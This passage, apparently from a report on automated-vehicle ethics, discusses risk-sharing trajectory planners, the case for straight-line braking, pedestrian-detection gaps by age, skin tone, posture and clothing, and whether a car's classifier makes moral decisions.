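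Tolksdorf and colleagues object instead that existing planners calculate risk only from the automated car's point of view. A car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot may accurately predict that driver's path, while the driver doesn't know the car is there. Tolksdorf and colleagues also object that Geisslinger and colleagues don't account for a collision being worse for one party than for the other. This seems mistaken about severity, because the masses in the delta-v formula give the two parties different results.

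Their own planner can minimise the car's risk, everyone else's risk or an average of both. They tested it in 683 simulated scenarios, 547 of which involved a T-junction. Minimising the average instead of only the car's own risk raised the car's risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. At one junction, the car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle when minimising only its own risk, but waited for the vehicle to pass when minimising the average. Minimising only everyone else's risk gave the worst overall result, since it put the automated car at considerable risk without helping the others much more than averaging did.

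The other vehicles again followed fixed paths, and Tolksdorf and colleagues chose by hand how uncertain the other drivers were about the automated car. The percentages describe a calculated risk cost, not injuries. The severity functions take the angle and speeds as inputs, so mass can affect them only through how designers set the function for each kind of collision.

*A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) evaluates a path against the reasons of the people it affects, rather than by a single sum of harms. These people include road users, policymakers and society at large, and they may rank safety, legality and efficiency differently. This approach makes disagreements easier to see, but someone still has to settle them before the car moves.

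### The case for simply braking

Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that a car doesn't need to compare targets. If it can't stop in time and every path ends in a collision, it should brake as hard as it can in a straight line. If that is always the least risky option, Lin's examples of the SUV and the motorcyclists no longer apply, since the car would never swerve towards any of them.

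Her first reason is that a car brakes and steers with the same limited tyre grip. Grip used for steering isn't available for braking, so a car that swerves and still hits something does so at a higher speed than if it had only braked. If the car brakes or steers too hard, the tyres slide and grip even less.

A sliding car may also spin and strike something side-on. Davnall cites a British study of drivers' risk of death at different values of delta-v, which is the change in speed, not the speed of impact as she describes it. At 30 mph, the risk was 3 per cent in a frontal impact and 25 per cent in an impact on the driver's side of the car. At 40 mph, the figures were 17 and 85 per cent. A planner that chose a target of the right mass would usually reduce the risk by less than these differences.

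Her other main reason is that the car has limited information. To justify a swerve, it would have to be sure that whatever lies to the side is much less valuable or fragile than what lies ahead. Its sensors view a crowd from the side, so they may miss the people at the back. They can't reliably distinguish a sturdy adult from a frail one under a winter coat, and there may be a hidden ditch in the verge. People also jump out of the way in unpredictable directions, and a car is easiest to dodge when it brakes in a straight line.

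The Tempe crash supports her view in one respect. Uber's software planned to steer towards the side the pedestrian was walking to, but earlier braking would probably have let the pedestrian get clear.

Davnall relies on textbook physics and published injury statistics, and doesn't test the rule on a track or in simulation. She also overstates how much steering reduces braking, because she simply adds the two forces together. They act at right angles, so under the usual simple model of a tyre, a car that uses half its grip to steer still has about 87 per cent of its grip left for braking.

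Speed makes a bigger difference. A car's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed, but the time it needs to move sideways by a given amount doesn't depend on speed. This comparison assumes that the tyres can accelerate the car at 7 m/s² in any direction, that there are no delays, and that moving 1.5 metres sideways is enough to miss the obstacle.

| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance to move 1.5 m sideways with half the grip |
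|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 8.8 m | 10.3 m |
| 100 km/h | 55 m | 26 m |

On these figures, braking needs less room than steering below about 47 km/h and more room above it. The calculation is idealised, since a real car takes time to begin turning, has to straighten up afterwards, and is still going fast at the end. But it casts doubt on Davnall's claim that a swerve sharp enough to avoid an obstacle must be absurdly risky at high speed. Her rule looks strong on a city street with people on the pavement but much weaker on a motorway with an empty lane alongside. She could answer that an empty lane takes the case outside her dilemma, in which every path ends in a crash, but the car must detect whether the lane is empty before it can determine which kind of case it faces.

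She limits her solution to cases with one vehicle and admits that a lorry coming head-on may be a reason to steer. She is less worried about being hit from behind, because cars have crumple zones and the two vehicles will be travelling at similar speeds. This overlooks motorcyclists, who have no crumple zone. They were the ones hurt in the Zoox crashes that led to NHTSA's investigation *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), which closed in March 2025.

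One of Davnall's examples makes the damage score relevant again. A tarpaulin blows off a vehicle in the next lane while a large truck is close behind the automated car. If the car brakes as hard as possible, the truck may hit it, whereas driving into the tarpaulin would do little harm. Davnall worries about how much freedom a car should have to judge which objects are worth hitting, and leans towards caution. But any car that brakes less for a tarpaulin than for a person has already made that judgement. Her argument removes most of the need to choose between victims, though the car must still recognise whether a potential victim is in front of it.

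As Hölzer (2025) explains in *Enter Technico*, UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, lets a car steer around a danger only if doing so is at least as safe for its occupants and other road users as braking. The car must not cause a collision with anyone in its predicted path, or force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably. Hölzer, who works on driving ethics for Mercedes-Benz but writes in a personal capacity, concludes that braking should be the default until cars can manage the uncertainties of steering. This is easier to defend than Davnall's position that cars should always brake. It also still requires an estimate of harm, because a car can't establish that a swerve is at least as safe as braking without comparing the harm each could cause.

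### Moving over for a lorry

Mass can affect how a car drives even when no crash is expected. Google's patent *Controlling vehicle lateral lane positioning*, from the early years of the project that became Waymo, describes software that estimates how long the car will be alongside another vehicle and adjusts the car's position within the lane. A car passing a lorry might move slightly away from it, as many human drivers do. The patent shows that engineers considered the idea, but it isn't evidence that Waymo's taxis do this today.

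Suppose the 2,000-kilogram automated car is between a 20,000-kilogram lorry and a 1,000-kilogram hatchback. By the earlier formula, the automated car would take 91 per cent of the change in speed in a collision with the lorry, but only 33 per cent in one with the hatchback. Moving 20 centimetres away from the lorry therefore makes sense for the automated car's passengers. It also brings the car 20 centimetres closer to the hatchback, whose driver would take the other 67 per cent if those two collided.

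Moving twenty centimetres away from a lorry and towards a smaller vehicle makes very little difference on any one trip, and it may lower the total risk, since a crash with a lorry can be much worse. But a fleet would repeat the manoeuvre millions of times, and each time it would shift risk onto the people in the smaller vehicle. Davnall's rule does not apply here, because there is no emergency to brake for.

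## Which people are detected less reliably

An automated car can put some people at more risk by detecting them later or less often than others. Matthew Avery, then research director at Thatcham Research, a British car-safety organisation, saw no reason to expect this. In the 2021 Driving.co.uk article *'No reason' self-driving cars would be racist, says safety expert*, he said that visual sensors view the world in more or less uniform greys and so do not distinguish people by race. He said they don't register gender either, but "use stature, morphology and movement to judge size and shape".

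Avery was answering the Law Commission, which was drawing up the UK's legal framework for automated vehicles. The Commission had warned that the vehicles might have difficulty recognising dark-skinned faces in the dark, and that developers might not have trained them on the full variety of wheelchairs and mobility scooters.

The sensing Avery describes is close to the size-and-shape classifier that Cunneen and colleagues imagine. Such a classifier could still treat groups differently. A grey image records how light or dark each surface is, so skin and clothing can affect how well a person stands out. Size and outline also vary with age and disability. If $x$ is something the software measures, such as height, the share of a group that it misses is

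$$P(\text{miss}\mid\text{group})=\sum_x P(\text{miss}\mid x)\,P(x\mid\text{group}).$$

Suppose a detector misses 40 per cent of people under 1.2 metres tall and 10 per cent of everyone else. If 90 per cent of young children but only 1 per cent of adults are under that height, the detector misses 37 per cent of the children and about 10 per cent of the adults, even though the software has no field for age. Experiments are needed to measure how large such gaps are in practice.

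### Children

The largest gap in the published tests is between children and adults. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, ran eight camera-based detectors on 8,311 street images from four public datasets. Two annotators marked each clearly visible pedestrian as an adult or a child, which gave 19,524 adults and 591 children. The study counted a person as missed if none of the detector's boxes overlapped the true box by more than half.

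| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 5.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 5.0 |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 3.4 |
| RetinaNet | 14.4% | 44.3% | 3.1 |
| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% | 1.4 |
| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% | 1.5 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 1.3 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 1.4 |
| Average | 23.8% | 43.9% | 1.8 |

The average gap between children and adults is 20 percentage points, and it was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. The trend across detectors worries me more than the individual ratios, because the more accurate detectors were mostly better at finding adults. The two most accurate detectors missed children about five times as often as adults, while the least accurate missed them only 1.4 times as often.

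 They found more children as well, but the improvement for adults was proportionally much greater.

At night, the detectors missed 63 per cent of children and 38 per cent of adults. The percentages imply that only 71 children appeared in the night images, so the figure for children is rough. Li and colleagues tested whether the overall gap arose because the data contained more adults than children. They discarded up to 80 per cent of the adults, and the gap barely changed. But every version contained the same 591 children, so the test can't show whether those children were typical.

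Li and colleagues suggest that the detectors miss children because children look small in the images. Children tended to have small bounding boxes, and so did the people the detectors missed. The explanation is plausible, but Li and colleagues didn't compare children with adults whose boxes were the same size, so shape or a shortage of children in the training data may also contribute.

If size is the cause, distance matters too. A person of height $H$ at distance $d$ appears about $fH/d$ pixels tall, where $f$ describes the camera's magnification. With an $f$ of 2,000 pixels, a 1.73-metre adult appears 50 pixels tall at 69 metres, and a one-metre child does at 40 metres. Suppose a detector can only detect people who appear at least 50 pixels tall. A car at 80 km/h that responds in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs 46 metres to stop, so it could stop in time for the adult but not for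 the child. At 40 km/h it needs 14 metres and could stop in time for either.

Lidar wouldn't remove this difference. If a lidar's pulses are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically, then at 40 metres about 27 of them would land on an adult's upright outline 0.6 metres wide, and about 10 on a child's outline 0.4 metres wide. Lidar measures the child's distance directly, and ten points may be plenty for detecting an obstacle, but they give a classifier less information.

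### Skin tone and gender

The evidence on skin tone is much weaker than its publicity suggests. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) tested eight versions of two standard detectors on street images from the United States. It compared results for 387 people with lighter skin and 100 with darker skin, all large enough in the image for a person to judge their skin tone. It scored the detectors by average precision, which counts both misses and false alarms.

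| Overlap required between the boxes | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 92.0 | 91.4 |
| At least 75% | 67.1 | 55.9 |

The detectors found people with lighter and darker skin about equally well, but drew less accurate boxes around those with darker skin. The boxes were around whole people, although the Driving.co.uk article describes the difference as one in picking out faces. A box 60 centimetres wide that is 10 centimetres too far to one side passes the looser test and fails the stricter one. An error that small would rarely affect whether a car brakes.

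A vertical error can matter more, because a car with a single camera may estimate distance from where a person's feet appear in the image. With the camera from the earlier example, mounted 1.5 metres above a flat road, a box just too high to pass the stricter test would place an adult at 36 metres instead of 30. Wilson and colleagues don't report in which direction the boxes were off.

The researchers acknowledge that their sample was small. They estimate that a single model's score could be off by 17 points for people with darker skin and 8 points for people with lighter skin. Confirming a true gap of 5 points would take about 4,000 people with darker skin and 12,000 with lighter skin. They are somewhat reassured that the gap appeared in every model, but all the models were tested on the same 100 people. The gap persisted when they excluded partly hidden people. It reversed at night, but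 that result was based on only 15 people with darker skin.

Li and colleagues had a larger sample, with 2,724 lighter-skinned people and 789 darker-skinned people. On average, their detectors missed 30.2 per cent of the lighter-skinned people and 29.7 per cent of the darker-skinned people. The gap was statistically significant for three detectors, all of which missed lighter-skinned people more often. The figures in the latest version of their paper don't support the summary in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), which says they found that detectors were more likely to miss people with darker skin.

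*FACET* (2023), a fairness benchmark for computer vision, also shows little difference between skin tones at the looser threshold, where a detector found between 98.6 and 99.0 per cent of people across eight tones. At the stricter threshold, it found 93.3 per cent of people with the lightest tone and about 91 per cent of those with darker ones, a much smaller gap than in 2019. The images aren't of driving scenes, so these results can't show how skin tone affects detection on a dark road.

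In daytime tests by Li and colleagues, the detectors missed 17.2 per cent of men and 17.3 per cent of women. At night they missed 33.2 per cent of men and 36.6 per cent of women, and the gap was significant for six of the eight detectors. Clothing or height might explain the gap, but the researchers didn't test either. Avery therefore seems roughly right about race, and about gender in daylight, but for a bad reason, because software that doesn't register gender can still miss more women.

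### Posture and outline

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) examined posture in 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. It calculated each person's posture from marked joints and tested eight detectors, including three versions of YOLOv12, a general-purpose detector released that year. On average, the detectors missed 22 per cent of people at the confidence threshold used in this table.

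| Comparison | Extra misses, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Legs together, compared with apart or bent | 6.8 |
| Elbows fairly straight, compared with bent | 4.9 |
| Seen from the side, compared with the front | 3.0 |
| Seen from the side, compared with the back | 6.3 |
| Ankle, knee or hip hidden | 21.1 |
| Wrist, elbow or shoulder hidden | 12.2 |
| Eye, ear or nose hidden | 4.7 |

Several of these factors can make a child waiting to cross at the kerb harder to detect. She is side-on to approaching cars, often stands with her legs together, and may have her legs hidden by a parked car. The detection penalties can't simply be added up, because the same people often fall into several rows.

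Detectors missed people with bent elbows less often, even though bent elbows often mean that someone is holding a phone or pushing a cart, which could confuse a detector by changing the person's outline. All these effects kept the same direction when Khoshkdahan and colleagues excluded people less than 110 pixels tall, so small figures don't explain them. They don't report matching the groups in other ways, so other differences could contribute. For example, people who stand still may more often be in a crowd, with somebody else in front of them.

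The detectors also differed greatly. Cascade R-CNN missed under 6 per cent of people and had the smallest gaps between groups. One version of YOLOv12 missed 3 per cent of people with no confidence threshold and 57 per cent with a threshold of 0.75. A developer can therefore reduce misses by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms, as with the cost ratios described earlier.

### Wheelchair users

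The best-known example of a detector failing a disabled person comes from *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles* (Moura, 2022), a brief for the Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund, a US advocacy organisation. A researcher tested a model on images of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet and legs. The model didn't recognise her as a person and indicated that the vehicle should continue through the intersection, where it would have hit her.

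Moura fairly calls this evidence anecdotal. The brief's account omits the model's name, the number of images the researcher used, and any comparison with somebody who wheels herself forwards. The evidence shows that one model could fail in this way, but not how often detectors fail wheelchair users or whether any car on the road used that model.

The mechanism is still believable. Most people travel in the direction they face, so software trained on them could predict that this woman will move away from the road when she is about to enter it, even if it recognises her as a person. A wheelchair can also hide part of the legs, and hidden legs caused the most misses in the posture study, although that study didn't report results for wheelchair users.

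Moura blames developers' habit of treating disabled people as "edge cases", rare situations that can wait. The datasets give this some support. According to *PMMA* (2026), which describes a new dataset from Polytechnique Montréal, the widely used driving datasets mainly label general categories such as pedestrians, cars and cyclists, without distinguishing pedestrians who use mobility aids. The standard nuScenes test leaves wheelchairs out, so software that had never detected one could still get a perfect score.

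Other datasets do label mobility aids, but mostly outside traffic. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes a dataset of over 17,000 indoor images, with separate labels for people with wheelchairs, crutches and walking frames. For *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026), Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues collected 467 images of wheelchairs that vary in frame, propulsion and appearance. Their models did well on clear images and worse on strongly blurred ones. The study aimed to help vehicles accommodate passengers in wheelchairs, so the results provide little evidence about detecting someone crossing the road.

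More data would help, but Moura points out that disabled people already face excessive surveillance, and that detailed records of their disabilities could expose them to discrimination. Moura therefore asks for safeguards on the data and for audits that involve disabled people and outside experts.

### Reflective clothing

Unlike the image studies, braking tests on a track measure what the car does. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund. The IIHS drove three 2023 cars at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the track in the dark. The table shows how much two of the cars slowed on average with low-beam headlights.

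| Car and road lighting | Black clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped in time in every run but one, and in that run it slowed by more than 80 per cent.

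These results are strong evidence against Avery's account. The dummy had the same height and build and made the same crossing in every outfit. Yet under the brightest lighting, the Mazda slowed by 84 per cent when the dummy wore black clothing and didn't slow at all when the same clothing had reflective strips on the limbs and joints. Something other than size, shape and movement evidently affected the outcome. IIHS doesn't know what went wrong in the Honda and Mazda systems. Such strips help human drivers recognise a moving person, which is why road workers wear them.

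*Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by the US motoring association AAA, describes a similar test on newer cars, again at 40 km/h. The test compared ordinary clothing with a fluorescent and reflective outfit for road workers, and each car made five runs per outfit at night.

| Car | Avoided the dummy, ordinary clothing | Avoided the dummy, high-visibility clothing |
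|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The cars avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs with ordinary clothing and 13 of 20 with high-visibility clothing, so the high-visibility outfit did not reduce avoidance overall. With only five runs, chance alone could easily produce a difference as large as the Accord's. But the Accord neither warned nor braked in any of its high-visibility runs at night, and a different Honda had not responded to reflective strips in the earlier tests, so Honda has good reason to investigate. In daylight, the Accord avoided the dummy every time in both outfits.

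These systems are improving quickly. When AAA tested earlier versions of the same four models at night in 2019, none avoided the dummy in any run.

### From one image to a whole approach

A car that misses a child in one image usually has more chances to detect them. If it takes ten images during an approach and each miss is independent, the average miss rate of 43.9 per cent from the age study means about 1 child in 3,800 would be missed in all ten. But if the detector misses the same children in every image, perhaps because a parked car hides their legs, 43.9 per cent would remain undetected. Tests on separate images can't show which of these extremes is closer to the truth.

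Late detection can also do harm. A tracker might require three detections in a row before it reports an object, to avoid reacting to brief false detections. If misses were independent and the system processed ten images a second, this would take about 0.5 seconds on average for an adult and 1.1 seconds for a child. At 40 km/h, the car would travel almost 6 metres further before responding to a child than to an adult.

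The track tests show the effect of late detection. In daylight, the Accord began braking 11 to 12 metres from the dummy in ordinary clothing. In one night run, it didn't brake until 6 metres away and hit the dummy at 17.5 km/h. That run would have counted as a success in a test that scored only whether the car detected the dummy.

The miss rates from research detectors don't apply directly to driverless taxis. A taxi that missed a quarter of all adults would not stay in service for long. Driverless taxis combine many images, usually with lidar and radar data, while the studies of age, skin tone and posture tested cameras alone. The relative gap between children and adults might still exist in these taxis, since it was widest in the most accurate detectors, but only tests of complete vehicles could establish this.

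The cars on the track were production models, but their braking systems only back up a human driver. Many of these systems use fewer sensors than a robotaxi does. The eight SUVs in IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* relied on one or two cameras, a camera with radar, or radar alone. If such a system doesn't respond to a road worker in reflective strips, an attentive driver may still stop. A driverless car has no driver to step in, so a similar failure in its software would be more dangerous.

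Human drivers also detect some people less reliably, such as those wearing dark clothes at night. About 77 per cent of US pedestrian deaths in 2023 happened after dark, according to AAA. An automated car that misses children more often than adults could still miss fewer children than a human driver would. It could also be safer than a human driver on average but worse at detecting wheelchair users. None of these experiments tested human drivers on the same scenes, so they can't show which groups would be safer with automated driving.

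## Whether classifying objects counts as making a decision

A detector that misses children more often than adults affects their welfare, although nothing in the software represents welfare. Cunneen and colleagues would say that a car with this detector makes decisions about those children. They state two premises and leave some of the reasoning to the reader. In full, the argument might go like this:

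1. Roads contain people who can get hurt.
2. A vehicle that drives itself has to act among them.
3. The labels it gives to objects change what it does.
4. So it makes decisions that affect people's welfare, even if its software represents only size and shape.

Most of the disagreement is about the word "decisions" in the conclusion, but the premises need some trimming too.

### Testing the premises

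*Autonomous Vehicles and Embedded Artificial Intelligence* says that the road network is "laden with human values" and that the software will inevitably face morally loaded events there. This premise is stronger than necessary. The argument only requires that people can get hurt, and better software won't remove that possibility. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2014) points out that a loaded lorry takes about eight seconds to stop from 100 km/h and a car about three. Nobody can reliably predict what everyone nearby will do for that long.

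The car also can't abstain. Carrying on at 40 km/h past the object at the kerb affects the child's safety as much as braking does, and stopping suddenly puts the people behind at risk. Goodall doubts that a person can take over when things get difficult. US highway designers allow drivers 200 to 400 metres to notice and respond to something unusual at 100 km/h, which is 7 to 14 seconds. In one test-track study of cars that kept their own lane, a quarter of the drivers were reading at some point. If a hazard leaves only two seconds to respond, the software will have to deal with it.

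The premise about labels is true of some scenes and false of others. Write $A(s,\ell)$ for what the car does in scene $s$ when the object's label is $\ell$. The label makes a difference in that scene only if

$$A(s,\text{child})\neq A(s,\text{bin}).$$

Classifying an object at the kerb counts as making a decision, because the car slows for some objects and not others. If the object is in the middle of the lane, a well-designed car brakes whatever the label. When the Cruise taxi drove off with a woman underneath it, the pedestrian label made no difference to how the car responded. Even when a label changes how the car moves, it affects welfare only if it also changes someone's chance of harm. The argument therefore shows that some labels affect welfare, but not that all of them do.

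Cunneen and colleagues overstate two points. They write that the decisions "directly" affect welfare, but a label affects people only through prediction, planning and braking. They also describe a vehicle programmed only to classify, but such a vehicle would never move. A car also needs a rule that connects "pedestrian" with slowing down, and measurements of size and shape don't supply one. Engineers write that rule or train a network to produce it, so however crude the classifier is, the way the car treats pedestrians reflects somebody's view or the training data.

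### Three things "decision" can mean

| Sense | At the kerb | Does it take moral reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting an output | The classifier gives the label "bin" instead of "child" | No |
| Selecting an act | The planner keeps the car at 40 km/h instead of slowing to 20 | No |
| Choosing for moral reasons | A driver slows down because a child could get hurt | Yes |

The argument works if "decision" means selecting an act. Selecting an output isn't enough, because a classifier running on a laptop does that and affects nobody on the road. The word doesn't have to mean choosing for moral reasons, because the premises don't involve such reasons. A reader who accepts the conclusion in the first sense would therefore be wrong to draw consequences that follow only from the moral sense, such as that the car is to blame for the choice.

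In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) defends the idea that computers can make decisions. He distinguishes a narrow sense of making a decision, arriving at a course of action, from a broad sense that includes investigating and evaluating the alternatives. Picking a card in a card trick is a decision in the narrow sense. Moor's example of the broad sense is Arthur Samuel's program for playing checkers (draughts), which looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a formula, and adjusted the formula's weights as it played more games.

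A planner that generates candidate paths, scores them and follows the best-scoring one does much the same, so it decides in Moor's broad sense. The classifier doesn't clearly decide in either sense, because a label isn't a course of action. Moor notes that programmers also speak of a computer "deciding" whether two strings of characters match, and concedes that someone might dismiss this as jargon. Assigning the label "bin" is closer to matching strings than to playing checkers. On this reading, the car makes the decision and its classifier supplies information for it.

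Moor argues that a decision need not be conscious, since people make complicated decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else. This seems right about selecting an act, but it doesn't show that moral choice is possible without consciousness. A distracted driver, unlike a planner that minimises an objective function, can still stop and consider what is at stake.

Lin's claim that some driving decisions "seem to require a sense of ethics" is ambiguous in the same way, because the people who design the car may need that sense even if the car doesn't. Martin Peterson, a philosopher quoted in Texas A&M University's *The ethics of AI* (2025), holds that AI can mimic human decision-making but cannot truly make moral choices. The argument about labels would hold even if Peterson is right.

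Moor also distinguishes decisions made under clear standards from those made under fuzzy ones. Under clear standards, anybody can check afterwards whether the decision was correct, so a good record is enough and reasons hardly matter. Moor compares this with betting on horses. Under fuzzy standards, as when a professor grades students, people disagree about what is correct and have to look at the reasons. There is a clear answer to whether an object was a child or a bin, but not to how much the car should slow for a small chance of a child, so a record of correct labels can't settle how much it should slow.

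### Where the classifier falls among Moor's ethical machines

In 2006, Moor divided machines by how ethics enters into them. Moor's *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) restates the division, and his *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* gives a plainer version. The last column of this table applies the division to driving.

| Kind | What makes it one | Moor's example | On the road |
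|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions help or harm people, whether or not anyone intended this | A watch that gets its owner to appointments on time | A size-and-shape classifier with default error costs, as part of a moving car |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built in ethical considerations, usually about safety | A cockpit alarm that warns of the ground | A car whose designers lowered the threshold for "child" |
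| Explicit ethical agent | It applies general ethical principles to different situations and resolves conflicts between them | Isaac Asimov's fictional robots with their three laws | Possibly a planner that weighs principles of harm |
| Full ethical agent | It also has consciousness, intentionality and free will | A normal adult human | Nothing so far |

The crude classifier is an ethical impact agent as soon as a car acts on its labels. Whether it is anything more depends on its designers' purposes, not its inputs. Two cars could use identical measurements of size and shape, but only the one whose designers had set a cost ratio to protect children would be an implicit ethical agent. In practice, any complete driving system is at least an implicit ethical agent, because its makers have built in some way of avoiding collisions.

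Moor also describes implicit unethical agents, such as a home computer that a virus has turned into a sender of spam. A car that used the "egoistic" error weights from the segmentation experiments could be another. Moor also imagines a program with the millennium bug, which does good before 2000 and harm afterwards, although the program itself hasn't changed. A classifier can likewise become harmful when its surroundings change. For example, one trained on streets without bins may be harmless on those streets until bins are put out on collection day.

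The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues is harder to place. It weighs overall risk against equality and the position of the worst-off in every scene, and Moor says an explicit ethical agent need only act "as if it had" general principles. But the planner's designers fix the weights, and it can't question them or explain why equality should count. Moor accepts that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may be a matter of degree, which is probably the best answer here. The roboticist Alan Winfield says in *how ethical is your ethical robot* that the step from ethical impact to implicit ethics is fairly small, the step from implicit to explicit ethics is much bigger, and the gap between explicit and full agents is huge.

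Moor proposes judging an explicit ethical agent mainly by the justifications it gives for its choices. In 2007 no car could give any. Some recent driving models output reasons along with a path, but this makes the proposal look weaker, because a network trained on human text may well generate the explanation that the car is slowing because a child could step out, whether or not that possibility affected the braking. Replacing the child with a bin and checking whether the car's speed changes would give better evidence.

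Philosophers also disagree about the word "agent". Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that Moor's weaker ethical agents are not agents at all. If so, the table classifies machines rather than agents, but a car with a protective threshold still differs from a car without one. By contrast, Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, argues that a robot can be a moral agent without being a person. It must be significantly autonomous from its programmers and operators, and people must be unable to explain its behaviour without ascribing to it an intention to do good or harm.

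A driverless taxi arguably meets the autonomy condition. It fails the intention condition, since an engineer can use a label, a probability and a cost ratio to explain why the car slowed. Such explanations are much harder to give for end-to-end networks, so saying that the car "wanted to protect the child" may be a convenient summary, as when people say that a word processor believes they have misspelt something. Moor calls this habit the "intentional stance", a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He stresses that people can adopt it purely because it is useful, but Sullins requires much more than usefulness.

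### Ethics without a moral machine

Evans, de Moura and colleagues, a group of philosophers and roboticists, argue in *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) that computers manipulate symbols without understanding them. For example, software can label an image "cat" without knowing what a cat is. They conclude that machines cannot make ethical decisions, but can act in ways that have ethical effects from a human point of view.

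Their illustration is a coffee machine that takes no coins and gives coffee to whoever its program selects. People who watch it for a while notice that it serves young men and never old women. The machine has no concept of age or sex, but everyone can still see that something is wrong with it, and the remedy is to constrain the program. An automated car is more like this machine than like an ordinary coffee machine, because it acts without waiting for a command each time. The example is probably the best answer to the objection that a machine with no values can't raise a question of values.

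The title is a little misleading, since the chapter goes on to put a good deal of ethics into the car's program. Every road user has a claim to safety, and human experts decide how strong each claim is. If a collision is unavoidable, the software estimates the expected harm to each road user $k$ from an action $a$:

$$H_k(a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,c_k\,\Delta v_k(s')$$

Here $s$ is the present situation, $s'$ is one that might follow, $\Delta v_k$ is the road user's change in speed in the collision, and $c_k$ is a constant that reflects how vulnerable that type of road user is. The constant depends on the label, so a child labelled "bin" again drops out of the sum.

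A "profile" then turns these estimates into an action. One profile protects whoever outside the car has the strongest weighting, unless the passenger would suffer severe harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that steering into a barrier gives the passenger an expected harm of 0.3 and that harm counts as severe from 0.6. The car would hit the barrier to spare a cyclist. If the passenger's expected harm were 0.7, the car would hit the cyclist. The software only compares numbers, using a weighting, cut-off and profile that people have chosen.

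Evans and colleagues suggest that the weightings could reflect road-user type, age group or even gender, where the public finds this acceptable. They say the aim isn't to reward popularity. The proposal is still uncomfortable, and it would need labels that a size-and-shape classifier can't reliably provide.

Evans and colleagues disagree with Goodall about ordinary driving. They say that in regular conditions the car can satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once, so rules for competing claims are needed only when something goes wrong. Goodall says that any activity that transfers risk from one person to another involves ethics, and gives an example from normal driving. A driver who crosses the centre line to leave more room for a cyclist makes the cyclist safer and oncoming drivers slightly less safe.

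Goodall's argument is stronger. The car divides small risks among people throughout a trip, even though most trips may end with everyone unhurt. Evans and colleagues seem to accept this, because their design applies the weightings in all driving situations, so that the car slows down for people with stronger claims or keeps further away from them.

Cunneen and colleagues have a different complaint about Goodall. They think that calling the software an artificial agent almost automatically leads people to treat it as a moral agent, which loads the discussion with emotion. *Autonomous Vehicles and Embedded Artificial Intelligence* describes a car without moral intelligence as handling a moral situation like a non-moral one, by comparing quantities. That description fits the planners in this report well. A planner that hits a child has compared two quantities that meant nothing to it, whereas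 a person who hits one has usually failed to see or to care.

Cunneen and colleagues do not always word this so carefully. They say that the car will "hold to identifiable values" of size, mass and speed, but these are measurements, such as an object being one metre tall. A value in the ordinary sense is a judgement, such as that missing a child is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and it is in the software either because a person chose it or because it was the default. If the car held values of size and speed in that sense, it would be the kind of moral agent that they say it is not.

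### The trolley problem and the Moral Machine

Much of the public argument about these questions has used the trolley problem. Philippa Foot introduced it in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed the variants that made it famous. Most people accept diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Far fewer accept pushing a large man off a bridge to stop it, although in both cases one person dies and five are saved. Philosophers compare the two cases to find out what matters besides the number of deaths.

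The Moral Machine was an online survey, presented as a game, in which players chose who would die when a driverless car's brakes failed. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) reports about 40 million answers from 233 countries and territories. Players generally spared humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. They knew exactly who was in front of the car, including whether a pedestrian was a doctor or a criminal, and exactly who would die. An automated car's classifier does not identify people in that detail, and the car cannot predict exactly who will die in a crash.

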